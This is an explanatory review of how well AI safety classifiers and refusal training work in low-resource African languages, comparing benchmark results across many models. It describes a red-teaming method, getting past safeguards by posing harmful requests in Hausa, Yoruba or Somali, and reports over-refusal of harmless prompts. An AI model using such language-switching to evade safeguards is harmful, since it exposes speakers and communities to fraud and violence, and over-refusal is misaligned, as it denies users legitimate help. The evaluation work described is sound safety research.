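# Safety classifiers and refusals in low-resource African languages

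## How AI models are kept from helping with harm, and what makes a language low-resource

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. The training that lets a model explain chemistry or draft a letter also lets it help with a poisoning or a fraud, so developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. They also run separate models, called safety classifiers, guard models or guardrails, that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe.

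*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers build and check their safety methods almost exclusively on English and other languages with plentiful text. Hausa, Kanuri and Fulfulde, which are spoken in northern Nigeria and the countries around it, each have millions of speakers. They are still low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text, labelled data or software support.

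### One request in Hausa, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Hausa for a text message that would trick a stranger into giving up a bank PIN. A product with a full set of safeguards has an input classifier that checks the request, a model trained to refuse it, an output classifier that checks the reply, and whatever account monitoring the company does afterward. A model that someone downloads and runs at home may have only its training to refuse.

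Before any of this, software splits the sentence into tokens, the short strings of characters that a language model works on. Developers choose tokens from strings that are frequent in their training text, so common English words mostly stay whole while words from a rarer language tend to break into fragments. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language technology for Hausa, lists this fragmentation among the language's difficulties and cites its complicated plurals and diacritics as causes. Having too little Hausa in the training text can therefore cause problems before any safeguard runs.

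The input classifier receives the prompt, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and returns a label, often with a score and a category such as fraud or violence. The developer sets the score above which the product blocks the request. For the classifier to work in Hausa, its underlying model must have processed enough Hausa to represent what the sentence means, and its training must have included labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. If those examples are all in English, the developer is counting on transfer, in which a Hausa sentence and its English equivalent produce similar internal states, so that the boundary learned between harmful and harmless requests in English also holds in Hausa.

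A developer could instead translate the prompt into English and classify the translation, but the classifier would then depend on the translation being accurate. When Lemofouet and colleagues used Google Translate to turn English safety examples into a Hausa training set, the translation softened the harmful language, and human editors had to restore the harmful meaning. It is reasonable to suspect that translating from Hausa into English has the same effect, but they did not test this.

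A classifier also needs a list of harms, and such lists reflect where they were written. Lemofouet and colleagues started from an English dataset with 19 harm categories and dropped four (copyright, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse) that they considered specific to the West or of little importance in the Hausa setting. That judgment is debatable for privacy. But someone has to choose the categories, and a developer who reuses an English list does so without checking whether they fit the new setting.

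If the input classifier passes the request, the model receives it together with the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. The model then writes its answer token by token. It can refuse without a separate yes-or-no step, because it has learned a strong tendency to decline requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data. Developers usually train this tendency in two stages, as Lemofouet and colleagues describe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. Preference optimisation then uses two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

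The model has to recognise fraud in a Hausa sentence and then write a refusal in Hausa, and being able to do the first does not guarantee that it can do the second. In their own experiments, Lemofouet and colleagues found that a model learned from training when to refuse more readily than how to refuse in fluent Hausa.

If the model complies and drafts the message, the output classifier labels the draft, usually with the request beside it, before the user sees it. An answer can be easier to judge than a question, because an innocent-sounding question may draw a plainly harmful answer. But the classifier has to read the model's Hausa, which may be much worse than the user's. If the model answers in English, the answer is in a language the classifier handles well, whatever the language of the request.

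Account monitoring reviews an account over days or months, using earlier classifier flags, samples or summaries of conversations, sign-up details, and the timing and volume of requests. A person or an automatic rule then leaves the account alone, warns the user or closes the account. Some of these signals don't depend on understanding Hausa, since a thousand near-identical requests in an hour are unusual in any language. But if a classifier misses harm in Hausa, the monitoring team has no flag to follow up, and a reviewer who cannot read Hausa has to trust a machine translation. These gaps matter most for organised users who return repeatedly, a concern in northeast Nigeria, where militant groups operate.

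Using several layers of protection helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, about one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If the layers all miss the same requests, because they learned from the same mostly English text, one in ten gets through. Real products presumably fall somewhere in between, and are probably closer to one in ten in Hausa than they are in English.

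### Refusals, deflections and errors

To keep the terms clear, suppose a publisher has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

A refusal is an answer that explicitly declines a request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A user might reword a refused request until the model complies, but a jailbreak doesn't have to involve a trick. Yong and colleagues (2023), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that harmful requests in low-resource languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, more easily than requests in higher-resource languages. By this definition, a Hausa speaker can use a jailbreak just by making a harmful request in Hausa, without disguising it, if the model gives the help.

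A deflection is a response that neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model misunderstood the request or wrote poorly. For example, the reader asks in Kanuri who the murderer is and gets two muddled sentences about the price of books. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request, as when the chatbot refuses to say who wrote the novel. Missed harm occurs when a classifier labels harmful content safe, as when an answer names the murderer and the publisher's output classifier labels it safe.

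Researchers turn these outcomes into rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model explicitly declines, and the attack success rate is the share that receive a substantively harmful answer. Deflections count towards neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100 per cent. Lemofouet and colleagues, however, define attack success as everything that is not a refusal. They had answers to harmful prompts graded only as safe or unsafe, so a muddled non-answer counts as a refusal. They noticed this problem because they graded the quality of the Hausa separately. They also describe AfriGuard, a 2026 dataset in ten African languages that has separate tasks for detecting refusals, classifying intent and classifying harm.

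### Hausa, Kanuri and Fulfulde

Hausa belongs to the Chadic branch of the Afroasiatic family, which also includes Arabic. It is spoken mainly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, and trade and migration have spread it to Ghana, Cameroon, Benin, Togo, Chad and Sudan, where it is often a common second language. Muhammad and colleagues group its dialects into western and eastern; *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) identifies the standard form as Kananci, the dialect of the city of Kano. Most writers use Boko, a Latin alphabet with a few extra letters, though the older Arabic-based script, Ajami, is still used in print and online. Everyday spelling omits tone and vowel length, so the written word *daga* can mean "from" or "battle" depending on the context, and a filter that searched for violent words one at a time would handle this ambiguity badly.

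Estimates of the number of Hausa speakers vary widely. Indiana University's *Language Information* page gives over 90 million, nearly 60 million of them first-language speakers. *The first large scale collection of diverse Hausa language datasets* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2021) gives over 100 million. Muhammad and colleagues give 200 million, made up of 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues give "more than 200 million", but this isn't independent confirmation, because they credit a similar figure to 2025 work by Muhammad, who is also one of their co-authors.

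*About Hausa*, an online textbook chapter by linwu, gives the usual explanation that estimates of the number of Hausa speakers depend on how one counts native and second-language speakers. This explains the lowest figures, such as the 40 million native speakers in *Natural language processing for African languages*. It doesn't explain the gap between the estimates of 90 million and 200 million, because both include second-language speakers and their first-language counts alone differ by a factor of two.

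The better explanation is that nobody has counted Hausa speakers. Nigeria, where most of them live, last held a census in 2006, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). Officials left religion and ethnicity out of that census, as Population Reference Bureau's *In the News the Nigerian Census* explains, so it can't be used to estimate the number of speakers even indirectly. Later figures are an assumed share of a projected population.

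Writers may also have mislabelled some figures when repeating them. *Hausa speakers in Nigeria now 120m*, published by The Eagle Online, reports that a colloquium at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria put native speakers in Nigeria at over 70 million and second-language speakers there at 40 to 50 million. The total is about 120 million, the same number that Muhammad and colleagues give for first-language speakers alone. This could be a coincidence. The colloquium also had a reason to count generously, since its communiqué treated the number of speakers as a major consideration in which language becomes official.

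A fair estimate is that Hausa has 90 to 200 million speakers, including 60 to 120 million who speak it as a first language. The lower half of the overall range seems safer because separate estimates cluster there, while only one set of related estimates reaches 200 million.

Kanuri is a Saharan language, usually placed in the Nilo-Saharan family, and most linguists consider it unrelated to Hausa. About 9.7 million people speak it around Lake Chad, in northeast Nigeria, southeast Niger, western Chad and northern Cameroon, with a diaspora in Sudan. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives these details and adds that Hausa has been taking over Kanuri's old role as a regional common language. The two main dialects are Manga and Yerwa, or Central Kanuri, although the translators who worked with Shaw and colleagues named several more. Religious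 scholars and court scribes wrote Kanuri in Ajami for at least 400 years. Since 1975 it has also had an officially approved Latin spelling based on Yerwa, so people collecting Kanuri text today have a standard to use.

Fulfulde, also called Fula or Fulani in English, belongs to the Niger-Congo family. *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages* (van der Westhuizen, Padhi and Niesler, 2021) describes it as a continuous chain of mutually intelligible dialects, mostly in West Africa with some in Central Africa. The chain runs from Senegal, where speakers call the language Pulaar, through Mali and northern Nigeria to Cameroon and beyond. Estimates put the number of first-language speakers at about 37 million, including some 17 million speakers of Nigerian Fulfulde and about one million speakers of Maasina Fulfulde, the Malian variety that van der Westhuizen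 and colleagues studied. Some reference works list the varieties as separate languages. The differences between them matter to developers because a product that "supports Fulfulde" may support only one part of the chain and work poorly for the rest.

Writers of Fulfulde use the Latin alphabet, the Arabic script or Adlam, which two teenage brothers, Ibrahima and Abdoulaye Barry, invented in Guinea in 1989. Van der Westhuizen and colleagues note that no script for Maasina Fulfulde is universally accepted, and they used Latin for their transcriptions. A computer stores the same sentence in the three scripts as three strings with no letters in common. A classifier trained on Latin-script Fulfulde would probably work poorly on Adlam text, though no measurement supports this inference.

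### A shortage of data, whatever the number of speakers

A language is called low-resource when developers can download little material in it, regardless of how many people speak it. Swedish has about as many speakers as Kanuri but is not considered low-resource. Good scholarship on a language does not change its status by itself. Inuwa-Dutse points out that linguists have studied and documented Hausa well by the standards of sub-Saharan Africa, but language technologists still class it as low-resource.

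Kanuri shows why documentation is a poor substitute. It has a 373-page reference grammar from 1981, which Shaw and colleagues had to scan and correct by hand because no digital version existed. They then gave language models the grammar, a dictionary and English-Kanuri sentence pairs, in various combinations, and asked for translations into Kanuri. The sentence pairs helped most. The grammar alone was better than no help, but it was not enough. Human evaluators also found the models better at conveying meaning than at writing grammatical Kanuri. This is a safety concern because a harmful answer in broken Kanuri might still be usable.

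By this measure Hausa is far ahead of Kanuri and Fulfulde. International broadcasters, including the BBC, publish in Hausa, and Muhammad and colleagues compiled an online catalogue of Hausa datasets and tools for translation, speech recognition, sentiment analysis and news classification. Google Translate added Kanuri only in 2024, and Shaw and colleagues cite one small annotated collection of 3,000 sentences. In 2021, van der Westhuizen and colleagues found no existing speech or text collections for Maasina Fulfulde and built their own from radio recordings and web pages. Maasina Fulfulde is a Malian variety, so their 2021 finding does not show how much Nigerian Fulfulde data is available now.

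Hausa's lead in data is smaller when the subject is harm. The one dataset that Muhammad and colleagues discuss under toxicity detection contains about 800 social media posts. If a safeguard fails in Hausa for lack of data, it probably does no better in Kanuri or Fulfulde. This is also an inference, and it may be wrong in some cases, because a model that can barely write Kanuri may deflect a harmful request that it would have answered in Hausa.

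## How often models refuse harmful requests in African languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), mentioned earlier, found that under 1 per cent of harmful requests succeeded in English and 79 per cent in low-resource languages, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The rate for high-resource languages stayed below 15 per cent, according to a literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The 79 per cent figure includes every request that worked in at least one of several low-resource languages, Zulu among them, so the rate for a single language was lower. Deng and colleagues (2024) tested ten languages, including Swahili, and found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when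 users were not trying to bypass safeguards. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones differ a great deal from one another.

### The TukaBench prompts

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test prompts in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. The researchers started from JailbreakBench, a widely used English set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. They machine-translated the requests and had native speakers correct the output. The translated prompts keep the Western settings of the originals.

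The team also wanted prompts closer to what someone in Kano or Kampala might ask. Native speakers culturally adapted the 100 harmful requests before translation, rewriting them with African names, institutions and situations. Data collectors in Nigeria, who had not seen JailbreakBench, wrote another 343 prompts on topics it leaves out, such as regional conflict and local government, and translators changed the details to fit their own countries. Many Africans code-switch every day, mixing two languages in one utterance. To test this, the team had a language model mix English into the 343 prompts and human annotators correct the results. The code-switched set does not include Xhosa.

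Akinode and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter the locally written prompts and discarded those it refused trivially. The remaining prompts are therefore harder than a random sample of harmful requests, and probably hardest for GPT-5.2 itself.

In the main test, the models received each prompt as written. GPT-4.1, the LLM judge, labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or a deflection. Akinode and colleagues report averages for sixteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The averages exclude the code-switched prompts, and they also exclude Xhosa because some of its results were missing.

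The average refusal rate fell from 78.1 per cent in English to 62.7 per cent in the African languages. Attack success rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 per cent. Most of the drop in refusals was instead matched by a rise in deflections, from 6.1 to 20.1 per cent, in which the model didn't refuse but gave no useful answer.

Akinode and colleagues rightly warn against treating the steady attack success rate as good news. A model that deflects has not refused the request, and a later version that understands the language better may answer it. They point to xAI's Grok, where this seems to have happened. On the locally written Amharic prompts, Grok 3 deflected about 50 per cent and gave harmful answers to 13 per cent, while the later Grok 4.3 deflected 27 per cent and gave harmful answers to 18 per cent.

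The average also covers very different models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 81.0 per cent of the harmful prompts in English and 43.4 per cent in the African languages, and its attack success rate rose from 13.9 to 32.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, refused 80.7 per cent in English and 79.9 per cent in the African languages, and its attack success rate fell from 10.9 to 7.5 per cent. The two models' English refusal rates were almost the same, so they gave no indication of this gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate in the African languages, at 83.1 per cent against 90.7 per cent in English, although its attack success rate rose from 5.8 to 9.3 per cent. Attack success rose in ten of the sixteen models and fell in the other six.

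### Hausa in TukaBench

Akinode and colleagues give separate Hausa results for nine models. Each cell in the table below shows the English rate and then the Hausa rate, rounded to whole percentages. The refusal rates are 100% minus the rates of harmful answers and deflections.

| Model | Translated: attack success | Translated: refusal | Adapted: attack success | Adapted: refusal | Local: attack success | Local: refusal |
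|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 → 8 | 95 → 85 | 23 → 21 | 74 → 68 | 24 → 26 | 68 → 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 → 4 | 99 → 93 | 7 → 8 | 90 → 88 | 9 → 10 | 83 → 82 |
| Grok 3 | 26 → 37 | 72 → 54 | 34 → 42 | 58 → 32 | 39 → 37 | 48 → 44 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 → 10 | 86 → 82 | 20 → 10 | 77 → 83 | 24 → 16 | 73 → 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 → 6 | 96 → 88 | 8 → 10 | 82 → 65 | 19 → 16 | 72 → 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 34 | 98 → 45 | 17 → 43 | 74 → 24 | 23 → 31 | 71 → 39 |
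| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 → 3 | 94 → 92 | 11 → 6 | 78 → 83 | 20 → 13 | 70 → 75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 → 9 | 92 → 84 | 21 → 16 | 73 → 66 | 23 → 20 | 72 → 61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 → 14 | 100 → 75 | 12 → 13 | 78 → 61 | 22 → 15 | 71 → 62 |

Haiku 4.5 refused 98 of the 100 translated prompts in English and 45 in Hausa. It refused only 24 of the adapted prompts in Hausa, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 refused more than 80 per cent of them. A Hausa speaker's protection therefore depends heavily on which model a product uses, and companies often choose a smaller model because it is cheaper.

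Local content seems to matter about as much as language. Averaged over the nine models, attack success on the translated prompts is 6 per cent in English and 14 per cent in Hausa. On the locally written prompts, it is 22 per cent in English and 20 per cent in Hausa. These figures fit Akinode and colleagues' conclusion that tests made only of translated prompts understate the risk in real use. But the English advantage is largest on translated prompts and mostly disappears, at least for harmful answers, when the request is about a Nigerian institution or a local scam. One likely reason is that developers have trained their models on English requests much like those in JailbreakBench, which is public, and that this training doesn't cover questions about local fraud, even in English.

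Hausa does fairly well compared with the other languages in TukaBench. Akinode and colleagues group it just below Swahili, the best-resourced of the seven, while Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba show more deflection. Amharic has about as much digital text as Hausa but much higher deflection. They suspect the script is the reason, since Amharic is the only one of the seven not written in the Latin alphabet. If they are right, Hausa written in Ajami and Fulfulde written in Adlam may also do worse than they do in Latin letters, but TukaBench includes neither.

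Human graders found more harmful answers in Hausa. Three native speakers per language labelled answers from five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek 3.2) to the same 50 prompts, and the majority label counted. In Hausa they judged 47.6 per cent of the answers harmful, 42.8 per cent refusals and 9.6 per cent deflections. That was the highest attack success rate of the six languages they graded, and nearly the lowest deflection rate. They judged 34 per cent of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers harmful, far above the 4 to 10 per cent in the table. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and its mix may differ from the full set's, but the difference is large enough that the automated rates for Hausa are probably too low.

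Code-switching helped some models refuse. When Haiku 4.5 received the local prompts in Hausa mixed with English, its refusal rate rose from 39 to 60 per cent, while its deflection rate fell from 30 to 17 per cent and its attack success rate from 31 to 24 per cent. The English words presumably helped it recognise the request. However, attack success rose from 15 to 20 per cent for DeepSeek 3.2 and did not change for Opus 4.8 or Grok 4.3.

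This caution also led the models to refuse many of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 refused 72 per cent of them in English and 66 per cent in Hausa, so part of its good record on harmful requests comes from refusing prompts that merely look harmful. Opus 4.8 refused 46 per cent in English and 47 per cent in Hausa. Haiku 4.5 refused only 23 per cent in Hausa, but it deflected another 42 per cent and answered about a third. Because these prompts imitate harmful ones, the models presumably refuse ordinary questions much less often.

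### Models that barely write the language

TukaBench leaves out the languages with the least digital text because its makers needed translators and graders whose work they could check. Testing small models that people download and run themselves can partly substitute for testing those languages, since these models handle many African languages poorly.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. All four refused far less often in Somali. Refusals fell from 100 in English to 7 in Somali for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 83 to 5 for Cohere's Aya 23 8B, from 96 to 25 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 100 to 60 for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

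Most of the refusals lost in Somali were replaced by unclear answers rather than harmful help. Dahir classed answers as "unclear", a category close to deflection, if they were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. This category included 81 of Llama's Somali answers, 91 of Aya's and 71 of Qwen's. Aya's refusal rate was 78 points lower in Somali than in English, but it complied with only 4 harmful requests in Somali, compared with 17 in English.

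To test whether the models could write Somali at all, Dahir added 50 harmless prompts and labelled the answers by hand. Qwen gave no helpful answers, Llama gave one, and Gemma gave 16, far more than any of the other three models. Gemma was also the only model whose harmful answers were in coherent Somali, with nine out of ten coherent. It could therefore do the most harm in Somali, even though it refused the most.

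Comparing Yoruba with Nigerian Pidgin is useful because Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English and Yoruba does not. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts for Nigeria and sent them to six models, most of them small or several years old. Native speakers scored a sample of 120 answers from each model in each language.

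In Yoruba, three of the six models refused none of the prompts. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had refused 21 per cent in English. Its attack success rate also fell, from 34 per cent in English to 11 per cent in Yoruba, but the native speakers judged that it had understood only 8 per cent of the Yoruba prompts. In Pidgin, it understood half of the prompts, refused 8 per cent and gave harmful answers to 46 per cent, a higher rate of harmful answers than in English or Yoruba.

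OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had the most worrying results in Yoruba. It refused 47 per cent of the prompts in English but only 1 per cent in Yoruba, and its attack success rate rose from 18 to 41 per cent. Its ability to answer harmful prompts evidently carried over to Yoruba better than its tendency to refuse them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better, refusing 69 per cent of the prompts in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba and 67 per cent in Pidgin. Its attack success rate in Yoruba was only 6 per cent. It also understood more than 90 per cent of the prompts in all three languages, which suggests that a model can be both competent and safe in Yoruba.

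The attack success rate in Pidgin also varied with the subject of the request. Across the six models, it was highest for prompts asking for stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic, regional or religious groups, at 44 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for prompts asking for dangerous instructions.

### One model, several attack success rates

Several of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the published figures for it differ widely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the model complied with 82.9 per cent of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 11 per cent for the model in Yoruba.

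The two studies used different prompts, but scoring probably accounts for most of the gap. In the earlier study, the researchers translated the model's answers back into English and ran the safety classifier WildGuard on them. An answer that repeats the question or is off topic contains no refusal, so a classifier that sorts answers into refusals and compliance is likely to count it as compliance. The native speakers in the later study could see that the model had not understood the prompt. On this reading, both studies show that Llama 3.1 8B rarely refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, and the later one also shows that it rarely helps with them.

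*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the lower figure. The study ran 75 harmful prompts through the same model in English and five other languages, including Yoruba and Swahili, and used a small safety classifier to grade the answers. It found no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages. The rate of unsafe answers in Swahili was 10.7 per cent.

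They compare this with the 79 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023 and consider the fall consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4 was a much more capable model, and Yong and colleagues counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages. The native speakers' scores suggest that, at least for Yoruba, the rate was low because the model could not follow the request.

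### Conflicting results for Hausa

Two smaller studies of Hausa had conflicting results. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and reported refusal rates of about 90 per cent in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

Those rates rest on 14 prompts per language, so the Hausa figure represents five or six refusals, and changing one answer would shift it by seven points. The English prompts were blunt requests, while the prompts in the other languages placed the same kind of harm in a culturally familiar setting, so the results cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of framing. TukaBench suggests that local settings lower refusal rates in English too.

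Faruna also detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so a refusal written in Hausa could count as compliance unless it was very short. Faruna acknowledges this limitation, which means the true refusal rate in Hausa may be higher. The model also did not necessarily give harmful help in the other 60 per cent of cases. For the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anyanwu and colleagues found the same refusal rate in Yoruba, 55 per cent, but an attack success rate of only 6 per cent. Faruna did document one harmful answer in each of the four languages to a request that the model refused in English, so the weakness is real, but its size is uncertain.

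Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found one model that was safer in Hausa than in English. They used 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes and home-made firearms. Each request had four wordings, for a total of 240 prompts per language. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers as safe or unsafe.

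Claude Opus 4.5 gave safe answers to 45.0 per cent of the Hausa prompts and 36.7 per cent of the English ones, according to the paper's abstract, though its results tables list 44.6 and 37.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was about equally weak in both languages, at 27.9 per cent in Hausa and 25.4 per cent in English. GPT-5.1 showed the more familiar pattern, giving safe answers more often in English (45.4 per cent) than in Hausa (30.8 per cent).

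The Claude result is worth taking seriously, but it is not strong evidence on its own. The difference is 18 answers out of 240, and the 240 prompts are four wordings of 60 requests, so they provide less information than 240 separate requests would. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. Said and Sani count 18 cases in which GPT-5.1 was safe in English and unsafe in Hausa, but its total of safe answers fell from 109 in English to 74 in Hausa, which requires at least 35 such cases.

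A suggested reason Claude refuses more in Hausa is that it is less certain what the prompt means. Grading responses only as safe or unsafe cannot confirm this, because it does not separate refusals from deflections.

TukaBench offers better support because it counts refusals separately. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 83 per cent of the adapted prompts in Hausa and 78 per cent in English. For the local prompts, the figures were 75 per cent in Hausa and 70 per cent in English. Grok 4.3 also refused more of the adapted prompts in Hausa than in English. Both models refused slightly fewer of the translated prompts in Hausa. A few strong models therefore seem to refuse at least as often in Hausa as in English when the request concerns something local, but the results for GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 show that this cannot be assumed of other models.

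The two studies also differ on how safe the models are in any language. Said and Sani judged well over half of Opus 4.5's English answers unsafe, whereas Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in English 20 per cent of the time on TukaBench's local prompts. The later model may be safer, but Said and Sani's test was also stricter. They included matters that many models treat as minor, such as cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, and they counted partial or hedged help as unsafe. Some of their wordings sharply lowered the safety rate in both English and Hausa, so their totals mix the effects of wording and language.

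### Commercial chatbots and newer models

Commercial chatbots, through which most people use these models, now seem to comply only rarely with a harmful request just because it has been translated, at least in larger languages. In 2023, translating requests into Zulu and some other languages worked against GPT-4. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and found that translating a single harmful request was ineffective.

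The results are less reassuring when models can use tools, for example to retrieve documents. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten such models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. They called the tool in response to harmful requests 31.7 per cent of the time in English, 66.7 per cent in Swahili and 74.4 per cent in Igbo. A model that calls the tool has not refused at the start, but it can still refuse to give harmful help after seeing the results. The category contains only 18 requests, so the exact rates are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large across ten models. Gemma 4 31B also answered some harmful requests without using the tool, most often in Igbo, where it did so about a quarter of the time.

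Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 are among the newest models with published refusal rates in African languages, all from TukaBench. The results do not suggest that newer models are automatically safer in these languages. Sonnet 5 refused 83.2 per cent of the harmful prompts in English and 63.4 per cent in the African languages, a drop of about 20 points, while Opus 4.8 dropped by less than one point. Deflections replaced most of Sonnet 5's lost refusals, and its attack success rate rose only from 9.4 to 10.8 per cent. Akinode and colleagues used a later model, Claude Opus 5, to grade answers but did not test its refusals.

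### Kanuri and Fulfulde

The studies above contain no results for Kanuri or Fulfulde. A much broader study, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, which may include these two. Welo Data, a company that sells language data and evaluations, had earlier described what appears to be the same experiment in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). Neither Migone's abstract nor Welo Data's account lists the 78 languages or gives figures for Kanuri or Fulfulde.

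Migone took the requests that a model had answered safely in English and counted how many drew an unsafe answer in translation. The average ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 per cent, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable with TukaBench's, where attack success rose by little more than one point, because TukaBench measures the net change across all requests. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 20 different ones in Kanuri. Its attack success rate is unchanged, but by Migone's measure, 20 of the 80 requests it answered safely in English have become unsafe, a rate of 25 per cent. Welo Data also reports the net change in unsafe answers, which ranged from under 6 percentage points in some models to 25 in others.

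Migone's measure is useful for judging whether English test results apply to another language. It is less useful for choosing a model, because nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the rates in three ways from the same answers.

The closest evidence on Kanuri and Fulfulde comes from results by language family. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 per cent higher in Nilo-Saharan languages (Kanuri's family) and Niger-Congo languages (Fulfulde's) than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If a model gave unsafe answers 20 per cent of the time in the Indo-European languages, it would give them roughly 29 to 32 per cent of the time in the other two families.

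Still, the average for a language family is weak evidence about any one language in it. In TukaBench, models did best in Swahili and much worse in Igbo and Yoruba, though all three are Niger-Congo languages. Migone also cautions that the differences between families are hard to separate from the quality of the machine translation. A garbled prompt may get a strange answer for reasons unrelated to safety training.

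The amount of text available in a language probably predicts how models respond to harmful requests better than its language family does. Small models are therefore likely to behave in Kanuri and Fulfulde as they do in Somali, seldom refusing, often deflecting, and rarely giving usable harmful help. Stronger models are harder to predict. They may refuse about as often as they do in Hausa, or they may behave as GPT-4o Mini did in Yoruba, where it was able to help with harmful requests but almost never refused them. These predictions are inferred from other languages, and only a test in Kanuri and Fulfulde, graded by people who speak them, could show whether they are right.

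## Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

A model that can barely write Hausa will rarely give usable harmful help in Hausa, whether or not it has learned to refuse. It will therefore look very safe on a test that only checks whether its answers are harmful. Lemofouet and colleagues saw this when they tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, before training it further. They gave it 500 harmful prompts from HausaSafeLM, the Hausa safety dataset they had built, and had Google's Gemini grade the answers. Gemini labelled all 500 answers safe, which gave the model a refusal rate of 1.000.

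Gemini also rated the quality of the Hausa as low in 96.2 per cent of the answers and high in 0.4 per cent. Given a prompt about shoplifting from an American chain store, the model described the store. It answered another harmful request by repeating words from the prompt. Lemofouet and colleagues noted that neither answer contained a refusal, but both counted towards the perfect refusal rate because the only labels were safe and unsafe. The four versions they trained later also scored 1.000, so the rate cannot be used to distinguish between the five.

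The 96.2 per cent isn't exactly a deflection rate, because it may include some clear refusals in English or Chinese. Gemini was instructed to give the lowest grade to answers written entirely in the wrong language.

Harmless questions are a better check on whether the model could understand Hausa. On 200 such questions written by native speakers, its helpfulness score was 0.256, with one point for a helpful answer and half a point for a partly helpful one. It answered one question, about a millet dish, in Chinese. Even this score may be too high, because when the model was asked to name the ruler of Kano, it wrote a circular sentence with no name in it, and Gemini marked that as helpful.

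Lemofouet and colleagues also report that the model wrongly refused only 9.6 per cent of the harmless questions, which doesn't fit the helpfulness score. Gemini could label these answers helpful, partial or refused. If it labelled 9.6 per cent as refused, the rest were at least partly helpful, and the helpfulness score would be at least 0.452. The 9.6 per cent probably covers only explicit refusals, while non-answers also get zero for helpfulness. If that is right, between 49 and 74 per cent of the answers to harmless questions were useless.

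### Grading the language along with the safety

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a grading scheme that gives no credit to answers that are harmless by accident. Its prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, are in English and ten African languages, including Hausa. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marked each answer for safety, language quality and cultural understanding, which means reading local names, places and customs correctly. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the African scores are averages over the ten languages.

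| Score | GPT-5.6 Luna: African | GPT-5.6 Luna: English | Llama 3.1 8B: African | Llama 3.1 8B: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7 | 98.8 | 32.2 | 76.0 |
| Cultural understanding | 93.4 | 96.7 | 32.8 | 78.3 |
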